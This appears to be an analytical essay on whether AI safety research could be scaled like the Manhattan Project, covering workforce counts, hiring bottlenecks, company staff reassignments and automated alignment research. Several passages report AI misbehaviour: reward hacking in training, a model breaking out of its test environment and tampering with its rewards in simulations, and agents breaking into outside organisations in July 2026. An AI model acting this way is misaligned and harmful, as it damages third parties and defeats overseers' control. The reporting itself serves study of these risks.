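None of these figures show how many people would have entered the field anyway. ARENA, which is unusually open about this, reports that six of the 26 people on its 2026 summer course finished with a full-time safety job due to start within four months, but all six had their offers before the course began.

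### New researchers each year

According to a spring 2026 review of the field's hiring, an estimated 2,000 to 2,500 people would complete AI safety research fellowships that year. If three quarters of them stayed, the field would gain at least 1,500 people in a year, twice the 750 FTEs that McAleese's figures suggest for 2026.

That total must overstate the number of new full-time researchers. It would count someone like Szabo once for each fellowship. Some programs are short or part-time, some fellows are still students, and others study policy. By McAleese's figures, the technical field grew by only 130 to 160 full-time equivalents a year.

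MATS's totals suggest a higher number. If it runs three cohorts of 100 to 120 people a year and 75 per cent stay in the field, it will add 225 to 270 people annually, though some will work on policy and others were already in the field. And 75 per cent of the 500 people it has supported would be 375, more than a third of McAleese's combined total for technical and non-technical work. That seems a lot for one program, so either his total is too low or MATS defines working in the field generously, and probably both are true. A reasonable guess is that 150 to 400 people start full-time technical safety work each year.

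### Why organisations don't hire more of them

Late in 2025 MATS interviewed 23 hiring managers, research leaders and funders, mostly about technical work. They described plenty of talented junior people but too few senior ones to supervise them. Each senior researcher can supervise only a few juniors properly, so organisations look for people who need almost no supervision. They especially want "research taste", the ability to choose a promising question and drop an unpromising one without being told. Some interviewees thought even a three-month fellowship was too short to show whether someone had it.

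It may seem odd that mentors are scarce when MATS accepted only 27 per cent of the people who applied to mentor its winter 2026 fellows. But someone who can supervise one fellow for three months may have no time to manage permanent staff, and MATS may have judged many of the applicants too inexperienced. Its summer 2026 cohort had about 100 mentors. McAleese counted only 300 technical FTEs in 2022, so if nobody had left since then, 100 mentors would be equal to a third of everyone with four years' experience. (Some mentors work on policy, so the true share is lower.)

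Another explanation is that experienced people are available but organisations fail to recognise them. *New talent is coming to AI safety* (2026) draws on interviews with 18 professionals trying to enter the field and seven people involved in hiring.

Those 18 had an average of 15 years' experience. According to *New talent is coming to AI safety*, one organisation received 670 applications for a single post. A hiring manager routinely found at least 20 qualified-looking applicants in a round, yet posts stayed empty for months. One senior applicant went through eight hiring stages over eight months for a job managing a small team.

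Most of the 18 came forward after an earlier article on the same problem, so they were probably more frustrated than the average applicant. Their backgrounds ranged from technology to law and healthcare, so they are weak evidence of an untapped supply of research leaders. Some applicants with impressive CVs also did badly on organisations' trial tasks. The interviews do suggest that organisations could fill management posts faster if they accepted more risk, as a crash program would have to.

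Organisations rely heavily on personal networks when hiring. MATS's interviewees gave most weight to having worked with a candidate or to a trusted colleague's recommendation. The same approach didn't work for Oppenheimer when he needed junior staff, because nobody at Los Alamos had met them. Fellowships partly solve this problem by introducing junior people to researchers who can vouch for them.

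Research managers and heads of operations are also among the hardest people to find, according to the spring 2026 review. An organisation without them can't easily take on more researchers, even if it has the money.

Money seems less scarce than people to distribute it. Julian Hazell, a former grantmaker at the foundation Coefficient Giving, estimates that 30 to 60 people worldwide give away hundreds of millions of dollars a year in AI safety grants. Coefficient Giving, previously called Open Philanthropy, probably provides more than half of the philanthropic money. Authors thank it in 120 of the safety papers at the three conferences, and thank the next most frequent philanthropic funder in only ten. A project that it turns down may have few other sources of funding.

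Limited computing power restricts what people can study outside AI companies. A MATS fellow's computing budget is larger than the stipend but tiny compared with the cost of training a leading model. MATS's interviewees also described work that people can learn only at these companies. Engineers there have to make a commercial model less harmful without making it worse at coding or following instructions, and the companies mostly fill these jobs from existing staff.

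In an emergency, a government could supply money and computing within months. It couldn't produce experienced supervisors that quickly.

### Alignment research and prewar physics compared

| | American physics, 1941 | Technical AI safety, 2025–26 | Like for like? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stock | About 4,600 physicists, perhaps 2,300 with doctorates | About 600 FTEs in 2025; perhaps 750 to 1,500 in 2026 | No. A whole science in one country against a specialism worldwide |
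| Annual entrants | 186 new doctorates | Perhaps 150 to 400 | No. Universities recorded the doctorates; the other figure is a guess |
| Training | Probably about seven years after a first degree | Four to eight months of courses and fellowships, usually after a degree | No. The second figure leaves out earlier training |
| Main funders | Universities and the Rockefeller philanthropies | Coefficient Giving, AI companies and the UK government | Roughly |
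| Age of the field | About 60 years of doctoral programs, 20 of them with rapid growth | 25 years since the oldest organisation began; most are under seven years old | Roughly |

MATS most resembles the Rockefeller Foundation's physics fellowships in its funding. Coefficient Giving and other donors pay for MATS but leave the choice of fellows to people in the field, as the Foundation did. A single MATS cohort of 120 is more than twice the 40 to 55 physics fellows the Foundation could probably support at one time. The physics fellows already had a record of research, while many MATS fellows are doing their first serious alignment research.

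The two fields differ most in experience. Physics was a young profession in 1941, but technical AI safety is younger. If McAleese's estimates are right, half the technical safety staff of 2025 had joined in the previous three years. Some of that apparent growth came from a more complete list, but the field clearly has few people with ten years' experience. Los Alamos relied on people with that much experience to direct its half-trained students.

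The stock row makes alignment look smaller than it should. Most of the 4,600 physicists had never worked on fission, and Los Alamos recruited from physics generally. The nearest equivalent today is machine learning as a whole, where many people have relevant skills but no experience in alignment. If a laboratory hired only existing alignment researchers, even a small one would take a large share of the field. Oppenheimer's original plan for 100 scientists required about 4 per cent of American physicists with doctorates, while 100 people would be a sixth of the technical safety staff that McAleese counted in 2025.

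## Moving machine learning researchers into alignment work

An emergency alignment program that recruited from the whole machine learning profession, as Los Alamos did from physics, could draw on perhaps 20,000 to 40,000 researchers worldwide. The 750 to 1,500 people who already work on technical safety would be its core. If the others could do useful alignment work within a few months, a shortage of trained people would not hold the program back for long.

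### How many machine learning researchers there are

Nobody seems to keep a register of machine learning researchers, but the large conferences list the researchers who review submitted papers. According to *Maintaining Human Verification Capacity under Automation* (2026), NeurIPS listed 20,518 reviewers in 2025 and ICLR listed 18,325. Some people must have reviewed for both, so the two lists cover between 20,518 and 38,843 people.

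Not all of ICLR's reviewers are experienced. The list roughly doubled from 8,950 names in a year, and the profession can't have grown that fast. The organisers probably invited more students and newcomers to keep up with submissions, which had risen by 60 per cent.

Counting authors gives a similar total. ICLR, ICML and NeurIPS accepted 12,249 papers in 2025, and machine learning papers have about five authors on average, according to *Structural shifts in institutional participation and collaboration* (2026). That makes about 61,000 authorships, or about 31,000 people if each person co-wrote two of the papers on average.

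| Measure | Number | What it counts |
|---|---|---|
| NeurIPS area chairs, 2025 | 1,663 | People who oversee the reviewing, usually senior |
| Authors at ICML or NeurIPS, 2003–12 | 5,359 | Anyone with a paper there in those years, including people who have since left |
| NeurIPS reviewers, 2025 | 20,518 | People on one conference's list, whatever their experience |
| NeurIPS and ICLR reviewers, 2025 | At most 38,843 | Both lists added together, with some people counted twice |
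| Author places at three conferences, 2025 | About 61,000 | Each author once for every accepted paper |
| Author places on AI preprints, 2025 | About 247,000 | Each author once for every preprint, in all branches of AI |

Counting doctorates would match Harmon's figures for physics most closely, but it would leave out many people who do this work. Most of the programs listed in cleverhack's *AI Research & AI Safety Programs Map* (2026), a guide for people outside the usual hiring routes, require neither a doctorate nor a published machine learning paper. Company headcounts would include too many people. OpenAI's roughly 3,000 employees in 2025, for example, included sales and office staff.

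The number of senior researchers is much smaller and grows more slowly. Between 2024 and 2025 NeurIPS increased its reviewers by 50 per cent but its area chairs by only 19 per cent. *Persistence Paradox in Dynamic Science* (2025) follows the 5,359 people who published at ICML or NeurIPS between 2003 and 2012, before neural networks dominated the field. Some of them must have left research, so the number of people with over a dozen years' experience in machine learning is roughly the number of physicists the United States had in 1941, and probably lower.

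Oppenheimer first planned to recruit 4 per cent of American physicists with doctorates. The same share of the researchers on the conference lists would be 800 to 1,600 people, enough to double the technical safety workforce. One government could not recruit that many, because the lists cover the whole world and a secret American project would be unlikely to hire researchers working in China. But even if half were out of reach, the remaining 400 to 800 would be a large addition, so the objection holds as far as numbers go.

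### Would they know what to do?

Companies hiring for safety work often assume that general machine learning skill is enough. *come work on dangerous capability mitigations at Anthropic*, a 2025 recruitment post, asked for a strong machine learning background and said "No specific safety experience needed." Those jobs were about stopping people from misusing AI, a task an employer can define fairly clearly. But Anthropic's alignment researchers have asked for similar people, scientists and engineers "with strong experimental skills".

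Halberstadt (2026), in *Stop boycotting alignment roles!*, argues that if a candidate who worries about AI risk turns down an alignment job at Anthropic or Google DeepMind, someone just as good will take it. If he is right, the companies could expand their alignment teams quickly. But he expects the replacement not to care about existential risk, and he wants alignment staff to choose research that might still work on far more capable systems instead of fixing faults in current ones. He therefore seems to think that plenty of people have the engineering skill but fewer have the judgement to choose the right research.

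The hiring managers and research leaders whom MATS interviewed also thought that judgement was the scarce skill, and that people need years and a good mentor to acquire it. *Big Picture AI Safety* (2024), which reports interviews with people in the field, suggests that newcomers can't learn the subject from reading alone because many of its ideas are not written down anywhere and people pass them on in conversation. The countries that tried to copy the atomic bomb from documents had a similar difficulty.

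A more pessimistic view is that nobody, however experienced, knows what the extra staff should do. This was van Merwijk's main reason for doubting that 40 top scientists could solve the problem in a few years. The interviews in *Big Picture AI Safety* partly support him, since they revealed more disagreement on important questions than an outsider would expect. By contrast, the physicists who heard Serber's lectures in 1943 were unsure of several numbers but agreed about what a chain reaction was and which measurements would resolve their uncertainty.

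How much the missing theory matters depends on what kind of problem alignment is. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, thinks the risks depend mainly on how carefully companies build AI. He writes of these risks in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) that "with the right choices, we can make them very small". The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz calls this the "operational excellence" theory of alignment. In *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, he accepts that safeguards solve most of the problems with today's systems, but complains that Amodei never explains why he expects them to do the same for much more capable ones.

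If Amodei is right, a program could use thousands of competent engineers, because much of the work would be careful testing, monitoring and repair. If the problems go well beyond that, as Mowshowitz believes, most of those engineers would be improving present systems while the central problem stayed unsolved. Halberstadt describes a related dispute about "prosaic" alignment, the use of ordinary machine learning methods to align systems of the present kind. Its critics say it helps companies release products sooner without making superintelligence any safer. Its defenders reply that it is teaching researchers a lot and should at least let people use the next generation or two of AI safely.

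### What newcomers have done so far

Machine learning researchers can publish on safety soon after taking it up, as the jump in conference papers after 2023 showed. But publication is a weak test of usefulness, because reviewers judge whether a paper is new and sound, not whether it will make an AI system safer. Newcomers may also choose topics close to their old ones, which could be one reason so few of the papers were about AI control.

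A better test is a problem Anthropic had in the spring of 2026. The company trains its models partly by reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts tasks in practice environments and earns rewards for success. Sometimes the model earns the reward without doing the task, which researchers call reward hacking. According to Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), staff noticed in February that a model in training had started writing notes to "the reviewer" in its code, even when nobody had mentioned one. They discarded three days of training and changed the environments.

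By April, Anthropic's engineers were making environments faster than their colleagues could check them. The company stopped all changes to the environments for about a month. The people responsible for each environment tested and fixed it, while specialist teams rebuilt the review system. They flagged more than a tenth of the environments for various faults and put those back into use only after repairs.

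Anthropic later tested whether such faults were dangerous by training a model on 80 environments that earlier models had exploited or that reviewers had found exploitable. In simulations, the resulting model broke out of its test environment, attacked other computer systems, tampered with its own rewards and gave advice on biological weapons to satisfy a grader. Anthropic's ordinary models did nothing as severe in the cybersecurity simulations.

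A company can put many engineers to work on an alignment problem within weeks if somebody has already found the cause and divided up the job. At Anthropic, that preparation took several generations of models. The work still required judgement. Human reviewers mistakenly dismissed some automated warnings as false alarms, so faulty training environments stayed in use longer.

Anthropic was judging its own work, and it doesn't claim that reward hacking is the only cause of misalignment. But the experiment connected one cause with one kind of harm and suggested what to fix, which weakens the claim that alignment has no theory at all. Los Alamos staff could learn in a similar way by detonating a test lens. Researchers can't yet run such a test on systems far more capable than today's, so the experiment doesn't resolve Mowshowitz's doubt.

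The number of experienced supervisors would also limit a surge. If half of the 750 to 1,500 people now in technical safety each supervised two newcomers, they could take on another 750 to 1,500, nearly the 800 to 1,600 that a Los Alamos-sized share of the profession would provide. But this is optimistic, because many of the present staff are new, and supervisors would have less time for their own research.

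### What changed after the incidents of July 2026

In July 2026 OpenAI announced that its AI agents, systems that carry out long tasks on their own, had broken into the AI company Hugging Face. KTVU's *Anthropic CEO announces delay in training company's latest AI model* lists later disclosures by three other AI companies. Anthropic reviewed 141,000 of its test runs and disclosed on 30 July that Claude had broken into three organisations. Meta reported a similar incident in August, and Google reported break-ins at three companies in September.

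These incidents probably count as a warning shot. Nobody reported a catastrophe, but lawmakers noticed, and OpenAI and Anthropic both agreed to admit more outside evaluators. The incidents are therefore an early test of whether people move into alignment work after a warning shot.

In the largest transfer that Anthropic described in August, about 150 product engineers moved to security, reliability and privacy work, and some researchers left the training of new models to work on safeguards and security. This was not a response to the July incidents, since it began in early April and most teams had met the conditions for returning to their old jobs by early summer, before the incidents. The work was also mostly not alignment research, since the engineers were protecting Anthropic's computers and data, for instance by reducing the number of accounts with access to its models.

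Much of the work in the month after the incidents was also of this kind. Anthropic's staff moved high-risk tests to better isolated systems and built software to stop a model that tries to escape. They also began investigating why the models had behaved as they did, and tentatively concluded that the models had explained away evidence that they were on the real internet and had been willing to do harm to complete a narrow task.

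According to Mathur, in *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January*, Anthropic had already moved dozens of technical staff from training and running models to alignment, security, monitoring and safeguards when Amodei announced at the end of November that it was moving more than 100 others, including senior technical leaders. The company was also postponing the training of its next model by at least six weeks.

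Anthropic has not said how many of them will do alignment research. If "dozens" means about 50, the two groups come to roughly 150 people, and an even split among the four kinds of work would put fewer than 40 in alignment. That is about as many people as McAleese counted doing safety research at Anthropic in 2025. The senior people may matter more than the total, since they could supervise others.

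| Time | Company | Change | Kind of work |
|---|---|---|---|
| April to early summer | Anthropic | About 150 product engineers reassigned, plus some researchers | Security, reliability, privacy and safeguards |
| July | Anthropic | Vacancies for 32 specialists | Preventing misuse |
| July | OpenAI | Safety merged into research; head of safety leaving | Organisation of existing staff |
| By November | Anthropic | Dozens of technical staff reassigned | Alignment, security, monitoring and safeguards |
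| From late November | Anthropic | More than 100 others being reassigned | The same four areas |

The July vacancies appear in OECD's *Anthropic Hires AI Safety Experts to Prevent Catastrophic Misuse* (2026), an automated summary dated several days before OpenAI's announcement, so they weren't a response to it either. Even the November transfer may not have been a response to the announcement. Amodei said no incident had prompted the delay. When he first called for slower development, in September in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), the first reason he gave was how fast AI had been advancing since the summer.

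OpenAI was reorganising its safety staff at the same time. *OpenAI folds safety into research as head of safety exits* (Stan, 2026) reported on 11 July that Johannes Heidecke was leaving as the company combined safety and research. The Financial Times then reported that OpenAI had disbanded its preparedness team, which assessed catastrophic risks. Senior staff in other teams took over subjects such as biological and cyber risk, according to Engadget's *OpenAI reportedly disbanded its preparedness team as part of a 'streamlining' process*. OpenAI disputes the report and says the team still exists (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI preparedness team*).

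OpenAI set up a dedicated "superalignment" team in 2023 to work on controlling AI much smarter than people, and broke it up the following year. Axios' *OpenAI's long-term safety team disbands* (2024) reports that both of the team's leaders left the week it was disbanded. One of them, Jan Leike, complained that the company had not given the problem enough computing power. OpenAI said it made the change because safety work belongs throughout the company. Spreading the work out may be sensible in ordinary times, but it makes it hard for outsiders to tell whether more people are doing it.

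InternetUA's *Компанії різко нарощують найм фахівців із безпеки ШІ* (2026) cites LinkedIn figures showing that AI safety vacancies rose by 91 per cent in the year to about October. These figures are weak evidence of how many people entered alignment research, because the category includes policy analysts and child-safety staff, and most of the year came before the incidents.

### What could persuade people to move

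Oppenheimer recruited during a war that many physicists thought the bomb might decide. Younger men faced the draft if they stayed out of war work, and Conant could negotiate with the physicists' employers on the government's behalf. Nothing comparable exists for AI, although companies can reassign their own staff almost as quickly. The engineers Anthropic reassigned stayed at the company, presumably on the same salaries, and unlike drafted soldiers, they could resign.

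The closest thing to a wartime appeal came from the careers organisation 80,000 Hours at the end of November. In *It's still up to us in 2027*, Rodriguez urged listeners to leave even important charitable work for AI safety. She fears humanity could reach a point of no return within 12 to 18 months. The usual courses and fellowships can take 13 months, so many of the people she persuades would finish training only around then. cleverhack adds that many programs starting in the winter had closed to applicants by October. Experienced researchers who could skip these programs might start sooner.

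The companies pay more. OpenAI offers up to $325,000 a year for a data scientist on its safety team, while the MATS stipend comes to about $83,000 a year before housing and food. A government could easily match company salaries for a few hundred people. Anthropic's stock market debut in November raised $81 billion, more than three times the cost of the Manhattan Project in today's money, so a lack of money is unlikely to stop it hiring more alignment researchers.

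Secrecy is harder to overcome. Los Alamos kept its work from outsiders, but its scientists could discuss the whole project at the weekly colloquium. AI companies keep their methods from one another and from many of the independent researchers who could check their work. Amodei promised evaluators the same access as employees, but Mowshowitz says companies have given them less, partly to protect intellectual property.

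OpenAI fired three safety researchers, Mikita Balesni, Tomek Korbak and Jasmine Wang, that autumn in a dispute over secrecy. Two of them had helped investigate the Hugging Face attack. In KJZZ's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026), Balesni says the company told him it no longer trusted him because he spoke too much to outside safety organisations. He denies sharing secrets. In a statement quoted in Financial Express' *OpenAI defends firing three safety researchers after ‘significant breach of trust’*, OpenAI says it fired the three for mishandling sensitive information, not for raising concerns.

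OpenAI has not published the details, so outsiders can't tell who is right. Whoever is right, other researchers may now be more cautious about talking to people outside the company, as the three have warned. McAleese had counted only 15 people on safety research at OpenAI the year before, so the loss isn't trivial. 80,000 Hours also complained in November of new contract clauses "gagging staff" at AI companies. A crash program that needed experts from several companies would first have to persuade them to share what they know.

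Competition limits how long a company can keep its best people on safety. Amodei called a six-week delay substantial because leading American companies are often only a few months apart. CA23 (2026), in *Comments on Anthropic's Strategy*, estimates that when Anthropic most needs a lead to use for alignment, it may have less than a month. A company that moves 150 people to safety risks falling behind one that doesn't. Los Alamos and the radar laboratory didn't compete in this way, because both served the same government, which could choose between them.

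Competition for staff can also improve safety. When recruits choose Anthropic over other companies, Amodei asks them to tell those companies which of Anthropic's practices attracted them. He claims that the companies then take more interest in those practices. Mowshowitz likes the idea but points out that candidates might name a practice just to seem a good fit.

A national program would also need visas and security clearances for foreign researchers. A government could relax its rules quickly, but it would probably be most reluctant to do so for secret work on advanced AI.

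### Proposals for a "Manhattan Project for AI safety"

In a May 2023 essay for the Foundation for American Innovation, Samuel Hammond proposed to solve several of these problems by compulsion. The American government would force the leading AI companies into a joint project under the Department of Energy or another civilian agency, where they would disclose their plans in confidence and cooperate on alignment research. The riskiest training would take place in government data centres disconnected from outside networks. Companies could continue nearly all their commercial work, but would have to report moderately risky research and accept outside audits.

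In Hammond's plan, the companies would supply expertise, and existing alignment organisations would help set the research priorities or even run the project. Some of the data centres would provide a "jobs program" for people studying the insides of models, which he called labour-intensive. His example was an OpenAI study that used GPT-4 to explain the 307,200 neurons of an older model. Only about 1,000 of the explanations accounted for most of their neuron's behaviour. Hammond assumed that extra people would know how to make progress on the rest, which van Merwijk and others dispute.

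Salon's *Why we need a Manhattan Project for AI safety* (2023) proposes a similar "San Francisco Project" that would bring the brightest people together to make AI safe. The article concedes that "none of us have any idea how to align an AI", which supports doing more research but gives little reason to expect a crash program to succeed on schedule.

Calls for a Manhattan Project soon shifted from safety toward building advanced AI. *IV. The Project*, a chapter of Situational Awareness, predicts that once scientists agree that human-level AI is close, the government will start a project to build it, as it did with the bomb. In 2024 a congressional commission on China recommended a program for "racing to and acquiring" such AI, according to *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* (2025). *America's Superintelligence Project* (2025) argues that the government would have to deal with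 espionage first, because Chinese spies have almost certainly penetrated every leading American laboratory. Safety was at most one aim among several in these plans. *How Trump can make AI safe*, a later commentary in the Las Vegas Review-Journal, calls for a Manhattan Project to make AI controllable, which is close to Hammond's aim.

Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, opposed a Manhattan Project for AI in The Economist, in an article that his organisation headlined *Dan warns against a Manhattan Project for AI* (2025). He was responding to plans to build superintelligence before China does. He told Lawfare that he and his co-authors had published their own strategy partly because the United States and China were now so close. His objection applies less to a project like Hammond's. But Hammond also wanted the government to train models far more powerful than companies could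 afford, and a rival country might not see the difference between such a project and a race to superintelligence.

Amodei's plan is almost the opposite of a crash program. He wants laws to slow AI development so that safety work can keep up, including limits on how far AI systems may improve themselves, but he thinks a complete stop is neither feasible nor desirable. Hammond wanted to speed up alignment research and thought that only an implausible worldwide crackdown could hold AI back.

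A short delay would add few trained people. If 150 to 400 people enter technical safety work each year, only about 17 to 46 would arrive during Anthropic's six weeks. The company gains much more from the staff it has reassigned, who already know its systems and can start at once.

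## AI systems as alignment researchers

Los Alamos had punched-card machines to do arithmetic, but people had to decide what to calculate and what the answers meant. Alignment researchers can now hand over much more of their work to AI systems. An automated alignment researcher is an AI system that proposes, runs and analyses alignment experiments with limited human direction. If such systems work well, a company or government could add research labour by buying computing power, without moving staff from other jobs or waiting for new researchers to finish fellowships.

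In *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, Wen, Qiu and colleagues write that they wanted AI systems to do alignment research because they had far more promising research directions than people to pursue them. Their agents looked for ways to train a strong model using only a weaker model's supervision, and outperformed human researchers on that problem.

### Where people still spend time

In a typical automated project, a person first has to choose the problem and decide how to score the results. An agent then reads the literature, proposes an idea, writes the code and runs the experiment. A program or another AI model scores the result, and a person reviews the work and decides whether the result is correct and worth acting on.

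When agents speed up their part of the work, the human part takes a larger share of the total time. The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* reports that human code review has become the constraint at Anthropic, and that the company calls this an example of Amdahl's law. Under this law, the part of a job that nobody can speed up limits the gain from speeding up the rest. If human review takes two days of a ten-day project, agents that did everything else instantly would make the project only five times faster.

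### Ten alignment failures

In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) gave agents ten problems that researchers already knew how to measure with benchmarks.

| Failure | What the agents tried to stop a model doing |
|---|---|
| Sycophancy | Agreeing with a user who is wrong |
| Jailbreaks | Helping with a harmful request wrapped in a trick prompt |
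| Prompt injection | Obeying instructions hidden in a document or a tool's output |
| Power seeking | Taking covert or harmful steps to gain an unnecessary advantage |
| Deception | Lying under pressure |
| Hallucination | Making claims that a supplied source does not support |
| Social bias | Letting a person's demographic group determine what it writes |
| Privacy violation | Revealing or using personal information where it shouldn't |
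| Reward hacking | Exploiting a measure of success instead of doing what the user wants |
| Concealing uncertainty | Answering confidently when it doesn't know |

After four agents had surveyed the literature, five others, all running Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8, worked on each failure in parallel. Each agent chose a method and described it in a short paper before seeing any results. It then trained a small open model for about 30 minutes on one processor. A separate program scored the model and posted the result where all five agents could see it. The agents repeated this process for up to 48 hours, or until the scores stopped improving.

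Another copy of Opus 4.8 checked the code before each run. It rejected methods that used test data or copied the behaviour of a more capable model, so any improvement had to come from the method itself.

Chen and colleagues scored each method by the share of the gap it closed between the untrained model's result and a perfect result. A method that raised a model from 0.4 to 0.7 on a benchmark, for example, closed half of the 0.6 gap. For each failure, they combined the shares from three to five benchmarks using the geometric mean, which multiplies n shares together and takes the nth root. Shares of 0.8, 0.6 and 0.1 give 0.36, compared with an ordinary average of 0.5. A zero on any benchmark would make the whole score zero, so agents couldn't do well by fixing one benchmark and ignoring another. Chen and colleagues also disqualified any method that clearly damaged the model's general knowledge,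 mathematics or ability to follow instructions.

According to Anthropic, the agents closed between 26 and 96 per cent of the gap, depending on the failure. For all ten failures, the top method also improved results on a benchmark the agents had never seen. The best methods still worked on models up to 4.7 times larger, and they usually reduced the bad behaviour in Petri, a tool that tests models in simulated conversations.

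The title of the study's web version makes the bolder claim that automated researchers can "reliably" mitigate alignment failures. "Well-characterized" is more accurate, because people had already designed tests for every failure.

### Why the human comparison was uneven

Chen and colleagues also collected 30 ideas from 28 human researchers, covering seven of the ten failures. The researchers had worked in technical AI safety for 2.5 years on average, and each had published on at least one of the failures. They had up to eight hours to develop an idea. After an average of 6.4 hours of searching, the agents' best method beat the best human idea on all seven.

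Anthropic doesn't treat this as a direct comparison because the human researchers couldn't test and revise their ideas. The agents could see a score and try again, and their reported result was the best of roughly 150 attempts, so some of their advantage was luck. The scoring rule probably put the humans at a further disadvantage, because an idea that failed on a single benchmark scored zero and its author couldn't notice and fix the problem. On three of the seven failures, no human idea scored above zero without damaging the model's other abilities.

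Anthropic's figures for deception suggest that the best human researcher came much closer to the agents than the average one did. The agents closed 85 per cent of the gap on average across several runs, while the ideas of six human researchers closed 20 per cent on average. But Anthropic reports that Claude's best method performed 20 per cent better than the best human proposal, so that proposal must have closed roughly two thirds of the gap without any testing.

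People might have won if they had been allowed 150 attempts, but this would have been expensive. Chen and colleagues paid their researchers $150 an hour, or up to $1,200 for an idea. An agent cost about $4 an hour, so five agents working for 48 hours cost $960, not counting the cost of the processors they used for training.

Chen and colleagues also tested whether agents benefit from human direction. They started 30 runs from the human ideas and let the agents choose their own direction in another 30. The two sets performed about equally well. The comparison didn't test whether agents could do without human research, since the agents in both sets had read the same literature. On sycophancy, 98 per cent of the agents' methods built on one published technique.

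In another experiment, the weaker Claude Sonnet 5 prepared training data for an early version of Opus 4.8 that lacked most of its alignment training. After 60 hours and more than 50 attempts, it had closed 65 per cent of the gap, compared with 72 per cent for the released model. The setup is close to what a company would want in practice, with a weaker model helping to align its stronger successor. But Sonnet 5 was trying to improve scores on the same Petri tests that produced these figures, while Anthropic's full training has to deal with far more than ten failures.

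### Two questions without a score

Opus 4.8 did much worse when nobody gave it a score to improve. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) took the central questions of two unpublished NeurIPS submissions. One was about the personas language models adopt and how far people can control them. The other was how to detect when data in tables has changed too much for a model to handle properly. An agent had six days to write a paper on each question, with $3,000 of model use plus separate computing for experiments. The original authors then graded the results.

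They rejected both papers, scoring them 2 and 1 out of 6. The agents had done all the engineering, including repairing faulty computing environments and running hundreds of experiments. The organisers had to fix a software bug, extend the deadline and ask for clearer writing, but they didn't help with the research. Nine of the eleven collaborators who answered a survey question beforehand had expected the agents to get stuck on errors they couldn't resolve.

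The agents also started with sensible hypotheses, similar to the original authors' early ideas, but abandoned them after weak tests on small sets of hand-picked or artificial data. One agent planned to explore for 42 hours but settled on an approach after five. The other tried a few ways to detect changed data and, when they failed, concluded that no such method would work. Each agent spent less than half of its $3,000 budget.

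The agents could send their drafts to an AI reviewer, which rejected every one and raised many of the objections that the human graders later made. The agents added caveats and narrowed their claims when they needed to rethink the project. This suggests that an AI reviewer can recognise a bad paper before an agent can write a good one. But both papers were bad, so the study can't show whether the reviewer would have recognised a good one.

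Kirgis and colleagues repeated one of the projects with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and saw most of the same faults, but two research questions are still a very small sample. The graders knew that an AI had written the papers and may have preferred their own approach. Kirgis and colleagues also disclose that some core team members are known for doubting that runaway AI self-improvement is imminent, which could have influenced how they designed or interpreted the study.

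Both studies mainly used the same model, so the different results probably have more to do with the tasks. Opus 4.8 could improve a score through many quick attempts, but it was bad at deciding what evidence would answer a question or when to start again. *Three types of automated alignment work* (Cotton-Barratt, 2026) makes a similar distinction. Cotton-Barratt expects agents to become good at designing and running experiments fairly soon, but he groups designing the benchmarks, often the hardest part, with conceptual work such as deciding what alignment should aim for. Chen and colleagues had designed their benchmarks before their agents started.

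### How much research the companies say they have automated

Anthropic and OpenAI each published measures of research automation in September 2026. Anthropic used a scale, developed by the research organisation Epoch AI, that runs from no AI involvement (AL0) to full autonomy (AL5). According to Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?*, AI at AL3 does large parts of a task under close human direction. At AL4, where AI "leads", it completes most of a task from a general instruction while a person supervises.

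Anthropic found that Claude led 26 per cent of the company's AI research and development in August, up from less than 1 per cent in February. More than 90 per cent was at AL3 or AL4, and none was at AL5. Most of this wasn't safety research. In a sample week in July, safety work received about 6 per cent of the computing power used for AI research and development, and about 12 per cent of the portion that went to AI-driven work.

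OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) announced that the company had built an "automated research intern", which it defines as a system that can carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. By mid-August, OpenAI's research organisation was using 3.1 working days of agent time for every working day of human time. eWeek's *OpenAI's AI Research Intern Is Here* points out that this ratio measures work given to agents, not researchers replaced. More than half of the successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours involved at least one human intervention. People still set the research priorities and judged which results to pursue.

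Both companies were measuring themselves. Anthropic based its index on internal messages and documents, and OpenAI used an AI system to judge whether tasks had succeeded. Neither measured the quality of the automated research, and OpenAI calls its measurements preliminary. METR (2026) had already criticised Anthropic's February risk report for relying on a staff survey with a small sample and poorly framed questions. Using work records avoids some of those problems, but outsiders still can't check the ratings, though that may change if Anthropic gives outside evaluators the access Amodei promised.

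The pace may have increased since then. Mowshowitz's *AI #193* quotes an updated version of Anthropic's share-offering document, which warns investors that the company "may imminently meet" its own definition of dramatically accelerated progress due to AI. This warning is not a measurement of progress. In November, *AI #195* listed Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra among the new models, both more recent than any in the two studies. Nobody seems to have repeated either study with them, so the weaknesses that Kirgis and colleagues found may already be out of date.

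### How many projects people could review

If agents can do most of the work, the small number of alignment researchers might matter much less than the number of nuclear physicists did in 1943. The best evidence is that agents in Chen and colleagues' study did as well without a human idea as with one. The opposite view is that experienced people would become even more important, because they would have to choose the problems and judge a growing number of results.

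Suppose a full-time reviewer can properly review five automated projects a month, at about four working days each. The roughly 600 full-time staff McAleese counted in technical AI safety could then review 3,000 projects a month. If only 100 of them are qualified, they could review 500. A figure of 100 qualified reviewers is plausible, since MATS had about 100 mentors for its summer 2026 fellows.

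Agents could easily produce more than that. If a project takes six days, as in Kirgis and colleagues' study, one agent working continuously would finish five a month, exactly enough to occupy one reviewer. Anthropic had about 30,000 agents running at any one time in August. Many were probably doing much smaller jobs, but if 300 agents, 1 per cent of that number, worked on six-day alignment projects, they would finish 1,500 a month.

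| Qualified reviewers | Reviews a month, working full-time | Reviews a month, working half-time | Share of 1,500 projects reviewed, full-time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 600 | 3,000 | 1,500 | All |
| 300 | 1,500 | 750 | All |
| 100 | 500 | 250 | One third |

The half-time column is more realistic, because reviewers also have their own research to do and junior staff to supervise.

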